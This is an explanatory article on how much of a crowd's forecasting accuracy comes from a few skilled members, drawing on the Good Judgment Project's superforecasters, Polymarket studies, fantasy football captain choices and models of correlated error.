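# How much of a crowd's forecasting accuracy comes from a few skilled people

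## What it means for accuracy to come from a few people

An aggregate forecast combines many people's forecasts of the same event into one probability, by averaging them, taking their median, weighting them or letting the forecasters trade. It is usually more accurate than most of the people who contributed to it. The same holds for numerical estimates. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, 208 academic experts predicted the effects of 15 experimental treatments, and 96 percent of them did worse than the group's simple average. Companies use aggregate forecasts for new products, and governments use them for geopolitical events.

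A crowd's forecasts might be accurate because its members know different things and make different mistakes, which cancel out. Or the accuracy might come from a skilled minority, while everyone else adds little or even makes the combined forecast worse. The first explanation favours recruiting widely for a forecasting project, while the second favours finding a dozen good forecasters and using only them. The answer also affects what it means for an AI system to beat "the crowd", since 400 volunteers and 12 proven forecasters may not be equally hard to beat.

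### Polls, markets and scores

In a prediction poll, people state probabilities, and the organisers score each person and combine the answers with a formula. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. In an example from *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024), a contract pays $1 if the Republican candidate wins a US presidential election, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of about 30 percent. Many markets also have a market maker, a trader or program that stands ready to buy and sell at quoted prices. The organiser of a poll decides how much each person's forecast counts, while traders in a market decide this themselves by how much they are willing to stake.

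The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If someone gives a 70 percent chance that a government will fall this year, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it falls and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it survives. Lower scores are better, and a person who answers 50 percent to every question scores 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they really believe. Some studies, including the one by Atanasov and colleagues, add the squared differences for both outcomes, which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question, so scores range from 0 to 2.

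A good Brier score requires both calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so that about 30 percent of the events they put at 30 percent occur. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who says "30 percent" every morning has perfect calibration but no discrimination. An organiser can often correct poor calibration afterwards with arithmetic, but improving discrimination requires more information.

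Averaging damages calibration because it ignores whether forecasters have the same evidence. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) illustrates this with two coins, one fair and one with two heads. Somebody picks a coin at random, and two forecasters each see it come up heads on one flip. Each correctly puts the chance that it is the two-headed coin at 2/3. If they saw the same flip, their combined forecast should also be 2/3. If they saw separate flips, they have more evidence together than either has alone, so their combined forecast should be 4/5, but the average is still 2/3.

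An average of probabilities therefore tends to be too cautious when people hold different pieces of evidence. The usual correction, called extremizing, is to push the average away from 50 percent. A common formula replaces the average p with pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ), where a is a number above 1. With a = 2, it turns 2/3 into 4/5. But this correction would be a mistake for two people who saw the same flip, and the organiser cannot tell from the forecasts alone whether people saw the same evidence.

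### Breadth and skill

The best-known advocate of breadth is the journalist James Surowiecki, whose book *The Wisdom of Crowds* has a subtitle beginning "Why the many are smarter than the few". Another is Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, who stresses variety more than size. His central result, which he calls the diversity prediction theorem in *Leveraging Diversity*, is that the crowd's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus their diversity. Diversity here is the average squared distance between the members' estimates and the crowd's mean.

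Page applies it to the guesses of an ox's weight at a country fair that Francis Galton published in 1907. The average squared error of the individual guesses was 2,956.0, a typical miss of about 54 pounds. Their diversity was 2,955.4. The crowd's squared error was the difference, 0.6, so its estimate missed by less than a pound.

The equation holds for any set of numbers, which limits what it can prove. A person who guesses wildly raises both the diversity and the average error, and may well make the crowd less accurate. The two terms nearly cancelled in Galton's data because the guesses fell evenly on both sides of the truth, but the equation does not explain why the guesses fell that way.

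Page and the economist Lu Hong also made a stronger claim, about problem-solving. In their simulations, a random group of 20 problem-solvers almost always did better than a group of the 20 best, provided that all of them were competent and used different methods, and that the problem was hard. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) disputes this and argues that ability significantly outweighs diversity under more realistic assumptions. Even if the result holds, it concerns a search in which one person improves on another's solution, so it supports using a broad crowd for forecasting only by analogy.

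The opposing view is that accurate crowds are just groups of accurate people. The main evidence is that forecasting skill persists, so people with good scores in one year tend to have good scores in the next. The most famous of these people are the "superforecasters", the top 2 percent of participants in a tournament team called the Good Judgment Project. Skill here means a record of accurate forecasts. Atanasov and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that it has surprisingly little to do with education, professional experience or eminence.

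Advocates of breadth and advocates of skill disagree about how much each matters. Advocates of breadth accept that people in the crowd must know something relevant, and advocates of skill still average a dozen good forecasters instead of following only the best one. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) supports averaging, since it found that a weighted combination is almost always preferable to picking the single best member, even if the members are biased. Intermediate positions include keeping everyone but giving more weight to those with better records.

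### Four measures of a group's share

Claims that a few people produce most of a crowd's accuracy are based on at least four different measures, and a group can score high on one and low on another.

**Share of the profits** is the easiest measure to compute in a market, since the exchange records every trade. But a trader can make money without forecasting better than anyone else. *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) examines 738,393 trades made over about 24 hours on Polymarket, a large prediction market. The trades were in contracts on whether the price of Bitcoin would rise or fall in the next five minutes. Market makers ended $45,300 ahead and retail traders $66,700 behind.

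*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) describes Bartlett and O'Hara's finding that makers on another exchange, Kalshi, profit because traders systematically overbet one side. Makers can earn a decent profit by taking the unpopular side at a slightly favourable price, without any special insight into the event.

Luck also matters, because a single large bet can dominate a trader's results. In the Good Judgment Project's markets, traders' earnings ranks had a correlation of only 0.20 from one season to the next, compared with 0.38 for Brier-score ranks in its polls. Before fees, traders' gains and losses sum to zero, so someone would finish well ahead even if nobody had any skill.

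**Share of price discovery.** Price discovery is the process by which trades move a price toward the value that new information implies. It is closer to what people mean by "making the market accurate". According to The Jerusalem Post, Gómez-Cram and colleagues claim that about 3 percent of Polymarket traders account for most price discovery. Those traders' share of profits is a different figure, which Digital Today put at more than 30 percent with market makers included.

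This measure gives too much credit to whoever trades first. Suppose two traders read the same court ruling and one trades two seconds before the other. The first trader gets credit for the whole price change, even though the second would have moved the price to the same level two seconds later.

The choice of time interval can also change the answer. *Price Discovery Across Political Prediction Markets* (Aktuğ and Torul, 2026) compared nine betting platforms during the 2024 US presidential election. It used Hasbrouck information shares, a standard statistic that divides the lasting movements in a price among the places where people trade. Polymarket and the betting exchange Betfair together had nearly 85 percent of the total. Polymarket led in prices sampled every five minutes, but Betfair led in hourly prices.

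The **leave-out contribution** of a person or group is how much worse the aggregate forecast becomes without them. Budescu and Chen proposed it in *Identifying expertise and using it to extract the Wisdom of the Crowds* as a way to find the people worth weighting more heavily.

A forecaster's contribution to the crowd's accuracy can differ a great deal from their own accuracy. Nikos Bosse, a researcher at the forecasting site Metaculus, points out that a person who copies the crowd's forecast gets a good score but contributes nothing. Someone who thinks the crowd's forecast of 90 percent is much too high and enters 5 percent may get a terrible score but still pull the crowd in the right direction. When Bosse recomputed Metaculus's community forecasts without each participant in turn, more than 90 percent of the individual contributions changed the Brier score by no more than 2 percent. Frequent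 forecasters seemed to supply much of the benefit, since the average contribution improved the crowd's forecast but the average user made it slightly worse. Bosse ran no statistical tests and describes the work as exploratory.

In *Beyond forecast leaderboards*, Kim, Ray and Reich (2024) studied statistical models that predicted COVID-19 deaths. For one week in Massachusetts in December 2021, the least accurate of nine models contributed most to the accuracy of their average forecast, because its forecast was too high and the other eight were too low. Over two years and all 50 states, though, the more accurate models generally contributed more, although the most accurate one ranked second in contribution.

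The leave-out measure can seriously understate the value of knowledge that more than one person has. Suppose again that two experts watch the same flip and nobody else knows anything. Over many draws from the basket, their average forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.167. If either expert is removed, the score is still 0.167, so each has a leave-out contribution of exactly zero. If both are removed, the best remaining forecast is 50 percent, which scores 0.25. In a large crowd with many well-informed people, everyone's contribution can be close to zero for the same reason, even though the crowd's accuracy depends on what they know.

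One remedy is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages a person's contribution over every subgroup the person could join. It would divide the improvement of 0.083 equally between the two experts. Kim and colleagues applied a version of it to ten COVID-19 models. Five of the ten seemed to reduce accuracy when they removed one model at a time from the full set, but three of those five had a positive average contribution across all the subsets. The number of subsets doubles with each additional forecaster, however, so an exact calculation is impractical for a crowd of hundreds.

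One measure is the group's accuracy when used alone. The researcher aggregates only the group's forecasts and scores the result. This is the right measure for an organiser who wants to know whether a select crowd, a small group chosen for its past accuracy, could replace the full one. A good score does not show that the people left out know nothing, since two separate groups might each do as well alone as both do together.

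It is also hard to apply to a market after the fact. Traders react to prices that other traders have set, so deleting the majority's trades from the records doesn't show what price the minority would have reached alone. Finding that out properly requires running a second market.

### Why shared error decides the matter

A simple model shows when the few should beat the many. Take n forecasters and average their forecasts with equal weights. Measure each person's error against the best attainable probability, the one that somebody would state after using all the available information perfectly. Let s² be one person's error variance, that is, the average squared error of someone who has no tendency to err in one direction. Let r be the correlation between any two people's errors. The expected squared error of the average is then

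s²r + s²(1 − r)/n

The formula comes from squaring the sum of the n errors and dividing by n². The squared sum contains n squared errors, each equal to s² on average, and n(n − 1) products of two different errors, each equal to s²r on average.

Adding people shrinks the second term toward zero but does not change the first, which is the error forecasters share because they read the same news, rely on the same polls or make the same mistake about history. If everyone also leans in the same direction, the square of that lean is added to the error, and a larger crowd does not reduce that either.

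The table compares the expected squared error of the average forecast from 400 ordinary forecasters, with s² = 0.09, and from 12 skilled ones, with s² = 0.06. These values mean that a typical ordinary forecaster is about 30 percentage points from the best attainable probability, and a typical skilled one about 24. The figures in brackets are the equivalent numbers of independent forecasters, calculated with a standard formula, n/[1 + (n − 1)r], which Arbuzov (2026) applies to correlated judges in *Decision System Engineering*.

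| Correlation of errors (r) | 400 ordinary forecasters | 12 skilled forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.036 (worth 2.5 independent people) | 0.027 (worth 2.2) |
| 0.05 | 0.0047 (worth 19) | 0.0078 (worth 7.7) |

With a correlation of 0.4, the small group is clearly more accurate. The other 388 people add almost nothing, since 400 forecasters are worth 2.5 independent ones and 12 are worth 2.2. With a correlation of 0.05, the large group is more accurate, and its error is about 40 percent lower. Each group's skill is the same in both rows, so only the change in shared error determines which group is better. With these numbers, the two groups are equally accurate at a correlation of about 0.14.

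Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, called the upper bounds on how much information dependent sources can provide "remarkably low". *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of different language models. At that correlation, three models provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

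Differences in these errors look proportionally smaller in real Brier scores, which also include the unavoidable uncertainty of events. If the best attainable probability is 0.7, even a perfect forecaster has an expected score of 0.21. Adding this to the errors in the first row of the table gives scores of 0.246 and 0.237, so a 25 percent reduction in error becomes a 4 percent reduction in the Brier score.

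The model is crude because it treats disagreement as noise around the best answer. The example of the two forecasters who watched separate flips shows that disagreement can also reflect separate evidence, which a simple average uses poorly. The model also assumes that errors are equally correlated within both groups, which is doubtful because skilled forecasters may well follow the same sources and methods, or discuss the questions with each other. If their errors correlate at 0.6 while those of the ordinary forecasters stay at 0.4, the 12 score 0.038, slightly worse than the 400.

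In more general models, the best composition also depends on the size of the group and how much error its members share. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* finds that a small group should consist mostly of the most accurate type of forecaster, while a large group should consist mostly of the type whose members share the least error. Davis-Stober and colleagues conclude that the best person to add to a crowd is the one who differs most from the others.

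With the same numbers, two of the four measures can give very different results. If all 412 people's forecasts go into one simple average, and any two people's errors correlate at 0.4 whichever group they belong to, the average has an expected squared error of 0.0357. Without the 12 skilled forecasters it would be 0.0361, so their leave-out contribution is 0.0004, or about 1 percent. The average of those 12 people's forecasts alone has an expected squared error of 0.027, about a quarter lower than the full crowd's.

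## The Good Judgment Project: top forecasters against a crowd three times larger

The Good Judgment Project, a University of Pennsylvania research team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, competed in a US government-sponsored forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. In the last season, 139 of its best forecasters and 430 others answered the same questions in polls, and the smaller group's aggregate forecast had a 23 percent lower Brier score. This is strong evidence for relying on a few skilled people, but the two groups differed in more than skill.

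### The tournament and the top 2 percent

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, funded five university-based teams. Each team recruited volunteers, collected their probability estimates and combined them however it liked. *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016) puts the total at more than 25,000 forecasters and well over a million predictions. After the second year, IARPA stopped funding the other teams and the Pennsylvania team continued alone, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*.

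The questions concerned politics and economics, and each had a deadline. One asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Half of the questions stayed open for more than 82 days, and people could change their forecasts at any time. The project scored every forecast daily on the scale that runs from 0 to 2 and averaged the results, so people got better scores if they reached the right answer early. For example, someone who gave an event a 60 percent chance for 15 days and an 85 percent chance for the next 15 scored 0.18 if it then happened.

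Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests. More than 80 percent were men. They received gift certificates for taking part, regardless of accuracy, and the best forecasters appeared on leaderboards. The project randomly assigned people to work alone, in teams or in play-money markets, and gave some a short course in probabilistic reasoning.

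At the end of each season, the project invited the top 2 percent of forecasters in each condition to become superforecasters, ranking them by Brier score in the polls and by earnings in the markets. The first 60 superforecasters, five from each of 12 conditions, spent season 2 in five teams of 12.

Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, compared superforecasters' individual scores with everyone else's. Superforecasters averaged 0.25 in the first week of a question, slightly better than the 0.26 that untrained people working alone averaged in the last week, when they had far more news to go on. Superforecasters also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question against 1.6 for members of ordinary teams, and answering 95 questions against 61.

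Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, credit the project's lead over the simple crowd average partly to its elite teams and partly to its training, its use of ordinary teams and markets, and its aggregation algorithms. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* reports that the superforecasters' combined forecasts were about 30 percent better than the intelligence community's. But the intelligence analysts made their forecasts in an internal prediction market, so the difference could come from the method as well as from the people.

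### Four groups on 136 questions

Atanasov and colleagues used season 4 to compare aggregate forecasts. By then the project had enough superforecasters to fill both a poll and a market. In the polls, people discussed questions with their teammates, but each submitted a separate forecast. In the markets, people worked alone and traded with an automated market maker. This design had done better the previous season than one in which participants traded with each other. Each group forecast the same 136 questions.

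| System | Larger crowd | Superforecasters | Reduction in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team polls, project's algorithm | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) | 23% |
| Team polls, simple average | 0.228 (430 people) | 0.166 (139 people) | 27% |
| Markets | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) | 20% |

For scale, a forecaster who put 72 percent on the correct answer to every yes-or-no question would score about 0.156, and one who put 68 percent on it would score about 0.203.

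Because some questions are much harder than others, the researchers fitted a regression with a separate baseline for each question. Using superforecasters lowered the aggregate Brier score by an estimated 0.045, with a standard error of 0.010. Using a poll instead of a market lowered it by 0.015, which was not statistically significant. The superforecasters' advantage was about the same in polls and markets, and it remained when the researchers used a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

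The superforecasters' aggregate scored better because it had higher discrimination, meaning it was better at telling which events would happen. The Brier score equals calibration error, minus discrimination, plus a term for the questions' inherent uncertainty, which is the same for every group. In the polls, calibration error was 0.009 for the superforecasters and 0.008 for the larger crowd, while discrimination was 0.44 against 0.37. In the markets, the superforecasters were somewhat worse calibrated, at 0.021 against 0.011, but their discrimination was 0.43 against 0.38. Recalibrating the larger crowd's forecasts therefore would not have closed the gap.

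Mellers and colleagues found that individual superforecasters were better calibrated than other people in season 2. A crowd can apparently make up for that advantage. In the polls, this is partly because the project's algorithm was designed to correct the averages of both groups.

### The larger crowd was already weighted toward skill

The algorithm first discarded old forecasts, keeping the most recent 20 percent in the larger crowd and 73 percent among the superforecasters, who updated more often. It then took a weighted mean, giving more weight to people who had better past scores, updated often, spent more time on the site or did well on tests of intelligence and political knowledge. Past accuracy mattered most. The most accurate forecaster received about 16 times the weight of the median one in the larger crowd, and about 13 times among the superforecasters.

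The last step was to extremize the weighted mean by raising its odds to the power a. The project set a to the value that would have worked best in earlier seasons, which was 1.5 for the larger crowd and 1.32 for the superforecasters. An average of 70 percent became 78 percent in the larger crowd and 75 percent among the superforecasters. Extremizing suits groups whose members hold separate evidence, and the superforecasters discussed theirs intensively, which may be why their average needed less extremizing.

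When one person can count as much as 16 others, the larger crowd's score no longer measures only the benefit of having more forecasters. The algorithm lowered that score from 0.228 to 0.203, closing about 40 percent of the gap between it and the superforecasters' simple average. Some of the improvement must come from giving skilled members more weight, but the published scores do not separate that effect from the effects of dropping old forecasts and extremizing.

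Markets do some of this weighting by themselves. In two seasons of the tournament with more than 2,400 participants, *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* found that market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of poll forecasts. The season 4 scores of 0.215 and 0.228 are consistent with this.

Prices in the superforecasters' market were not extreme enough. When Atanasov and colleagues moved them closer to 0 or 1 (extremizing with a = 1.32), the score improved from 0.173 to 0.161, close to the poll's 0.156. So most of the small difference between the two elite systems came from calibration, and the traders had nearly as much insight into the events as the poll's members did.

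### How few superforecasters were enough

The project could rescore the polls with fewer forecasters, though it could not rerun the market with fewer traders. The superforecasters in the polls worked in ten teams of 12 to 16, and the rules discouraged teams from sharing information with each other. The researchers therefore drew random sets of teams, took simple averages of their forecasts and scored those averages.

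With all ten teams, the score was 0.166. With only two teams, or 24 to 28 people, it worsened to 0.176 on average, still far better than the 0.228 scored by the simple average of the larger crowd's forecasts. All ten sampled pairs of teams also beat 0.203, the larger crowd's score with the full algorithm.

These scores can be used to estimate roughly how a single team would have done. If teams are drawn at random and their forecasts averaged, the expected Brier score is a constant plus a second constant divided by the number of teams, as in the formula for shared error. Fitting this to 0.166 for ten teams and 0.176 for two gives about 0.189 for one team and about 0.164 for an unlimited number of similar teams. So a dozen or so superforecasters would probably have beaten the larger crowd. Adding hundreds more to the ten teams would have improved the score very little, because nearly all of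 the remaining error was common to the teams or unavoidable.

But a dozen superforecasters did a great deal of work. On average, each answered more than 70 percent of the questions and made more than five forecasts per question. A dozen equally talented people with less time might not do nearly as well.

### What the larger crowd lacked

An early INSEAD Knowledge report on the project's results said that the top 2 percent of forecasters had beaten the market by a large margin. A comment signed by Emile Servan-Schreiber, who has published research on prediction markets, called this a misreading and said that a market of top forecasters had instead beaten a market of less skilled ones.

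The distinction is important because the larger crowd in season 4 was unusual. The project had spent three years removing its best members and had replaced them with new people, so 62 percent of the ordinary forecasters in season 4 had only just joined. At the start, the algorithm had no tournament record to weight these newcomers by. A crowd that had kept its best members would surely have scored better than 0.203, though it is hard to say by how much.

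Atanasov and colleagues did not score a crowd that contained both groups, but Page's theorem about diversity puts an upper limit on what its score would have been. If all 569 people in the polls had counted equally, their average forecast would have scored at most 0.213, which is the average of the two groups' scores weighted by size. Any disagreement between the groups would have brought the score below that. Without the superforecasters, the score would have been 0.228, so their leave-out contribution is at least 0.015, or 7 percent.

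The mixed crowd could have matched the superforecasters alone only if the two groups' average forecasts differed by about 36 percentage points on a typical question. It is hard to believe that two groups reading the same news differed that much, so adding the 430 others with equal weights would almost certainly have made the superforecasters' forecast worse.

The larger crowd might still have helped if its forecasts had counted for less. By the same arithmetic, giving its average a small weight improves on the superforecasters alone if the two typically differ by more than about 18 points. Nobody has published that difference for season 4, so the comparison doesn't show whether the larger crowd knew anything useful that the superforecasters did not.

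Tetlock and Mellers, who co-wrote most of this research, also have a commercial interest in it because they co-founded Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters. The company advertises that 100 superforecasters beat systems combining machine learning with forecasts from more than 1,000 people. However, the tournament data are public, so outsiders can check the calculations. In *Elite-Only Financial Markets*, the economist Robin Hanson, who belonged to a rival team, discusses what the findings might imply for financial markets.

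### Selection, teamwork and practice

By season 4 the superforecasters had more experience than most of the people they competed against. They also had a title to live up to, and the project paid for them to attend workshops. In the polls, they were teamed with each other. Their advantage could come from any of these as well as from the ability that got them selected.

Selection can explain the result only if forecasting skill lasts from one season to the next. The correlation between seasons was 0.38 for ranks in the polls and 0.20 in the markets, so skill did last to some extent. The difference between polls and markets was clearest between seasons 3 and 4, when the correlations were 0.44 and 0.18. These figures leave out everyone who became a superforecaster, which probably makes skill look less stable than it was.

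A correlation of 0.38 is well above zero but still allows for a lot of luck. It implies that someone at the 99th percentile in one season will on average be at about the 69th in the next. A group chosen from the top 2 percent should therefore lose much of its lead, but Mellers and colleagues found no such decline in season 2. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) reports the same for a second year and concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

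*What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) provides the best evidence that joining an elite team made people more accurate. It compares forecasters whose season 1 scores fell just above or just below the cutoff for an invitation. They had almost the same record, so which side they landed on was largely chance. If those invited then did much better than the rest in season 2, the invitation was the likely cause.

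The invited forecasters improved more, by an estimated 0.265 standard deviations (standard error 0.035). This probably understates the benefit, because the researchers counted everyone invited, including those who declined. They attribute the improvement to teamwork, but an invitation also brought prestige and a reason to work harder, and this method cannot separate those effects from the help of good teammates. The estimate also applies only to people near the cutoff, and the very best forecasters may have gained more or less.

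The season 4 markets suggest that superforecasters did not need teamwork to beat a larger crowd. Traders worked alone, and 98 of the 122 superforecasters in the market had also worked outside teams the season before. The superforecasters still beat the ordinary market of 404 people by 20 percent, nearly the same margin as in the polls. Traders in both markets could learn from each other through prices, so selection, experience and motivation were probably enough to produce most of the gap between the markets.

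The effect of practice is harder to estimate. In season 3, all superforecasters competed in the same poll. Those who had already spent a season in an elite team scored about 0.171 as individuals, while newcomers promoted from independent polls scored 0.196. Experience may explain the difference, but the returning group had also chosen to stay for another year and may have been more committed, which matters in this task. According to *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), accurate forecasters spent more time deliberating and updated their beliefs more often. They also scored higher on cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness.

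Newcomers from the markets did about as well in that poll as newcomers from the other polls. Earnings are a noisy measure of skill across all traders, but the very top earners seem to have included skilled forecasters. Only 21 superforecasters had come straight from a market, so a moderate difference between the two groups could have gone undetected.

Superforecasters were not randomly assigned to the poll or the market in season 4. Most of those who already had the title chose between the two. Of the 107 who had been in elite teams in season 3, 85 stayed in the poll. This weakens the comparison between polls and markets more than the comparison between superforecasters and everyone else, because superforecasters had a large advantage in both the poll and the market.

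### Bias, information and noise

In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) ask what kind of error superforecasters avoid. They illustrate the three categories in the title with a game in which a forecaster predicts whether two tosses of a fair coin will both be heads.

With no other knowledge, the right forecast that a fair coin will land heads twice in a row is 25 percent. A forecaster who learns the result of the first toss should say 0 percent after tails and 50 percent after heads. This variation comes from information. If the forecaster has mistakenly seen the toss of an unrelated coin, the forecasts vary just as much but have no connection with the outcome, which is noise. A forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin favours heads will give probabilities that are too high on average, which is bias.

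In the full model, an event happens if a hidden quantity Z\* is above zero. Z\* is the sum of everything relevant to the event, including what nobody can know yet, and has a normal distribution with a variance of 1. Each forecaster perceives a distorted version, Z. The three components are then

- bias = E[Z] − E[Z\*]
- information = Cov(Z, Z\*), which runs from 0 for someone who knows nothing to 1 for someone who knows everything
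- noise = Var(Z) − Cov(Z, Z\*)

The forecaster is unaware of the bias and noise and reports the probability Φ(Z/√(1 − γ)), where γ is the information component and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Nobody can tell from one forecast whether an error came from bias or noise, but the two produce different patterns over many questions.

The researchers applied this to individual forecasts made 30 days before a question was settled. They used only yes-or-no questions and defined "yes" as a change from the status quo. The Brier scores here run from 0 to 1, half the range used for season 4. The last three columns show each component's contribution as a percentage of the score that the model predicts for the less accurate group, so the percentages do not add up exactly to the change in the actual scores.

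| Comparison | Brier score | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people working alone, against trained people in teams | 0.19 → 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Trained people in ordinary teams, against superforecasters | 0.14 → 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

The project assigned ordinary people to teams at random, so the improvement in the first row comes from teamwork. It is nearly as large as the improvement in the second row, which reflects both the selection of talented people and everything the project then gave them. This suggests that comparing superforecasters with people working alone greatly overstates the role of selection.

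Noise accounts for about half of the total improvement in both rows, bias for about a third and information for about a fifth. Because teamwork and superforecaster status improve forecasts in almost the same proportions, we can't tell from the model whether superforecasters were better forecasters to begin with or just had better teams.

Superforecasters' advantage over trained members of ordinary teams came more from lower noise than from more information. Their estimated noise was 0.28 against 0.65, and this difference contributed more than twice as much to their accuracy as their additional information, estimated at 0.60 against 0.44. This corrects the popular image of superforecasters as people who notice clues that others miss, and Satopää and colleagues suggest that discipline may matter more than creativity. The evidence that superforecasters were also less biased than ordinary teams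 is weaker, with a probability of only 73 percent. Satopää and colleagues also acknowledge that what their model labels noise may include systematic errors that it fails to describe.

Averaging can remove much of a crowd's noise even if none of its members are skilled. A companion paper, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues' *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, finds that simple averaging improves forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise. A large crowd can therefore match the roughly half of a superforecaster's individual advantage that comes from lower noise, provided its members' random errors are mostly independent. Averaging does little about a bias that everyone shares, and it cannot supply information that nobody in the crowd has.

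If that is right, superforecasters should have a smaller lead as a group than as individuals, and they did. Individually, they scored about 40 percent lower than trained people in ordinary teams, while the simple average of their forecasts scored 27 percent lower than the larger crowd's. How much the lead shrank is uncertain, because the two figures come from different sets of questions and different stages of a forecast, and many of the 430 were newcomers.

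## Forecasting contests: choosing a smaller crowd by its record

The superforecasters' results reflect both their selection and everything that followed it. Large prediction contests allow a cleaner test of selection alone. Researchers can choose a group of contestants by their earlier results, then combine the predictions those people made in a later season. The group exists only in the analysis, so its members get no title, workshops or teammates.

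### Picking captains in fantasy football

Goldstein, McAfee and Suri (2014), in *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, chose smaller crowds by their record in the Fantasy Premier League, an online game based on English professional football. About 2.5 million people, called managers, played in the 2012/13 season. Each manager picks a squad of 15 real players within a budget and earns points when those players score goals or otherwise do well. Every week the manager names one of them as captain, whose points count double. The researchers treated this choice as a vote for the player who would earn the most points that week.

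The researchers first checked whether skill affects scores in the game, since past results would not predict future ones if scores were pure luck. Managers who ranked ten percentiles higher in earlier seasons scored about 25 points more in 2012/13, on totals of roughly 1,800. The top tenth scored over 50 points more than the next tenth. The number of seasons played and the average past ranking together explained 23 percent of the variation in scores, equivalent to a correlation of 0.48. Some of this may reflect effort more than insight, because a manager who forgets to update the team will probably do badly every year.

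To test selection, the researchers downloaded the weekly choices of 100,000 random managers and excluded the 38,365 first-time managers. They ranked the remaining 61,635 with a formula that predicted a manager's score from experience and past ranking. The formula used only results up to 2011/12 from people outside this sample, so the ranking used no information from the season being predicted. For each group size k, they took the top k managers, found the group's most popular captain each week, and added up those captains' points over the 38 weeks.

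| Way of choosing a captain | Captain's points over the season |
|---|---|
| Copy one manager at random | 212 |
| Copy a random manager from the top 100 | 277 |
| Copy a random manager from the top 10 | 302 |
| Most popular choice of all 61,635 | about 280 |
| Most popular choice of the top k, for any k up to 10,000 | more than 300 |

About 30 randomly chosen managers together did as well as all 61,635. Adding more people beyond that point didn't help, but choosing better ones did. Combining the top managers also mattered, since 93 percent of the top 10,000 scored less than 300 individually.

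The select crowd could be large. The top 10,000 managers were 16 percent of the sample, and the score fell steadily only when the group became very large. Groups of a few dozen or fewer gave erratic results because one vote could change the choice of captain. These results support leaving out the less skilled majority, but they give much weaker support for relying on a dozen top managers. Giving better managers more votes made little further difference.

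The result comes from one season, and groups of different sizes often chose the same captains, so their high scores are not independent evidence. A striker who plays a full match and scores twice earns at least 10 points, so two such matches could account for the 20-point gap between the select crowds and the full one. The votes are also imperfect predictions, because managers can only choose a captain from their own squad, and those who want to overtake rivals have a reason to pick less popular players.

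### When one more person makes a crowd worse

Goldstein and colleagues explain the decline in large groups with a model in which managers vote on which of two players will do better. The best manager is right 80 percent of the time, and each successive manager's advantage over a coin toss is 2 percent smaller than the previous one's. Manager m is right with probability 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.98ᵐ⁻¹. Every manager does better than chance, yet a majority vote is most accurate with 61 voters. With thousands of voters, it is less accurate than the best manager alone.

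Each voter adds some signal and some noise. If k voters have an average advantage of A over a coin toss, the expected margin for the right answer grows in proportion to kA, while its random variation grows in proportion to √k. A new voter with an advantage of B improves the decision if

(kA + B)/√(k + 1) > kA/√k

This simplifies to B/A > √(k² + k) − k, and the right-hand side is close to 1/2 for all but the smallest groups. So a newcomer helps if their advantage is at least half the group's average. A group whose members are right 70 percent of the time would gain from someone who is right 60 percent of the time, but not 59 percent. In the first example, the 62nd voter has an advantage of about 9 percentage points, half the average of 17 among the 61 better voters.

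If everyone's errors are independent, the threshold is half of the average advantage, which is low enough to admit many mediocre people. If the errors correlate at 0.4, the threshold for a group of 61 rises to 99 percent of the average advantage. Only someone about as good as the existing members is then worth adding, because a newcomer cancels almost none of the group's noise.

Weak managers may also add nothing because the better managers already have the same information. Goldstein and colleagues show that the best weight for a less informed person's forecast can even be negative, if better-informed people rely too heavily on information that person also has.

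### Why about five people is a robust choice

Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, tested much smaller groups on 40 sets of laboratory estimates, in which nearly 1,400 people judged quantities such as temperatures, distances and prices. They also used about 28,000 forecasts of six US economic indicators, made by professional economists between 1969 and 2009. They ranked people by their earlier accuracy and averaged the estimates of the top few. Groups of three to six almost always beat the top-ranked individual, and did at least as well as the whole panel. The published version, *The Wisdom of Select Crowds* (2014), covered 90 data sets and found that groups of five were accurate under a wide range of conditions.

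Five people are enough to get most of the benefit of averaging. The formula for shared error implies that averaging five equally good people removes 80 percent of the error they do not share, and averaging ten removes 90 percent. The second five therefore improve the average only slightly, and they have weaker records than the first five.

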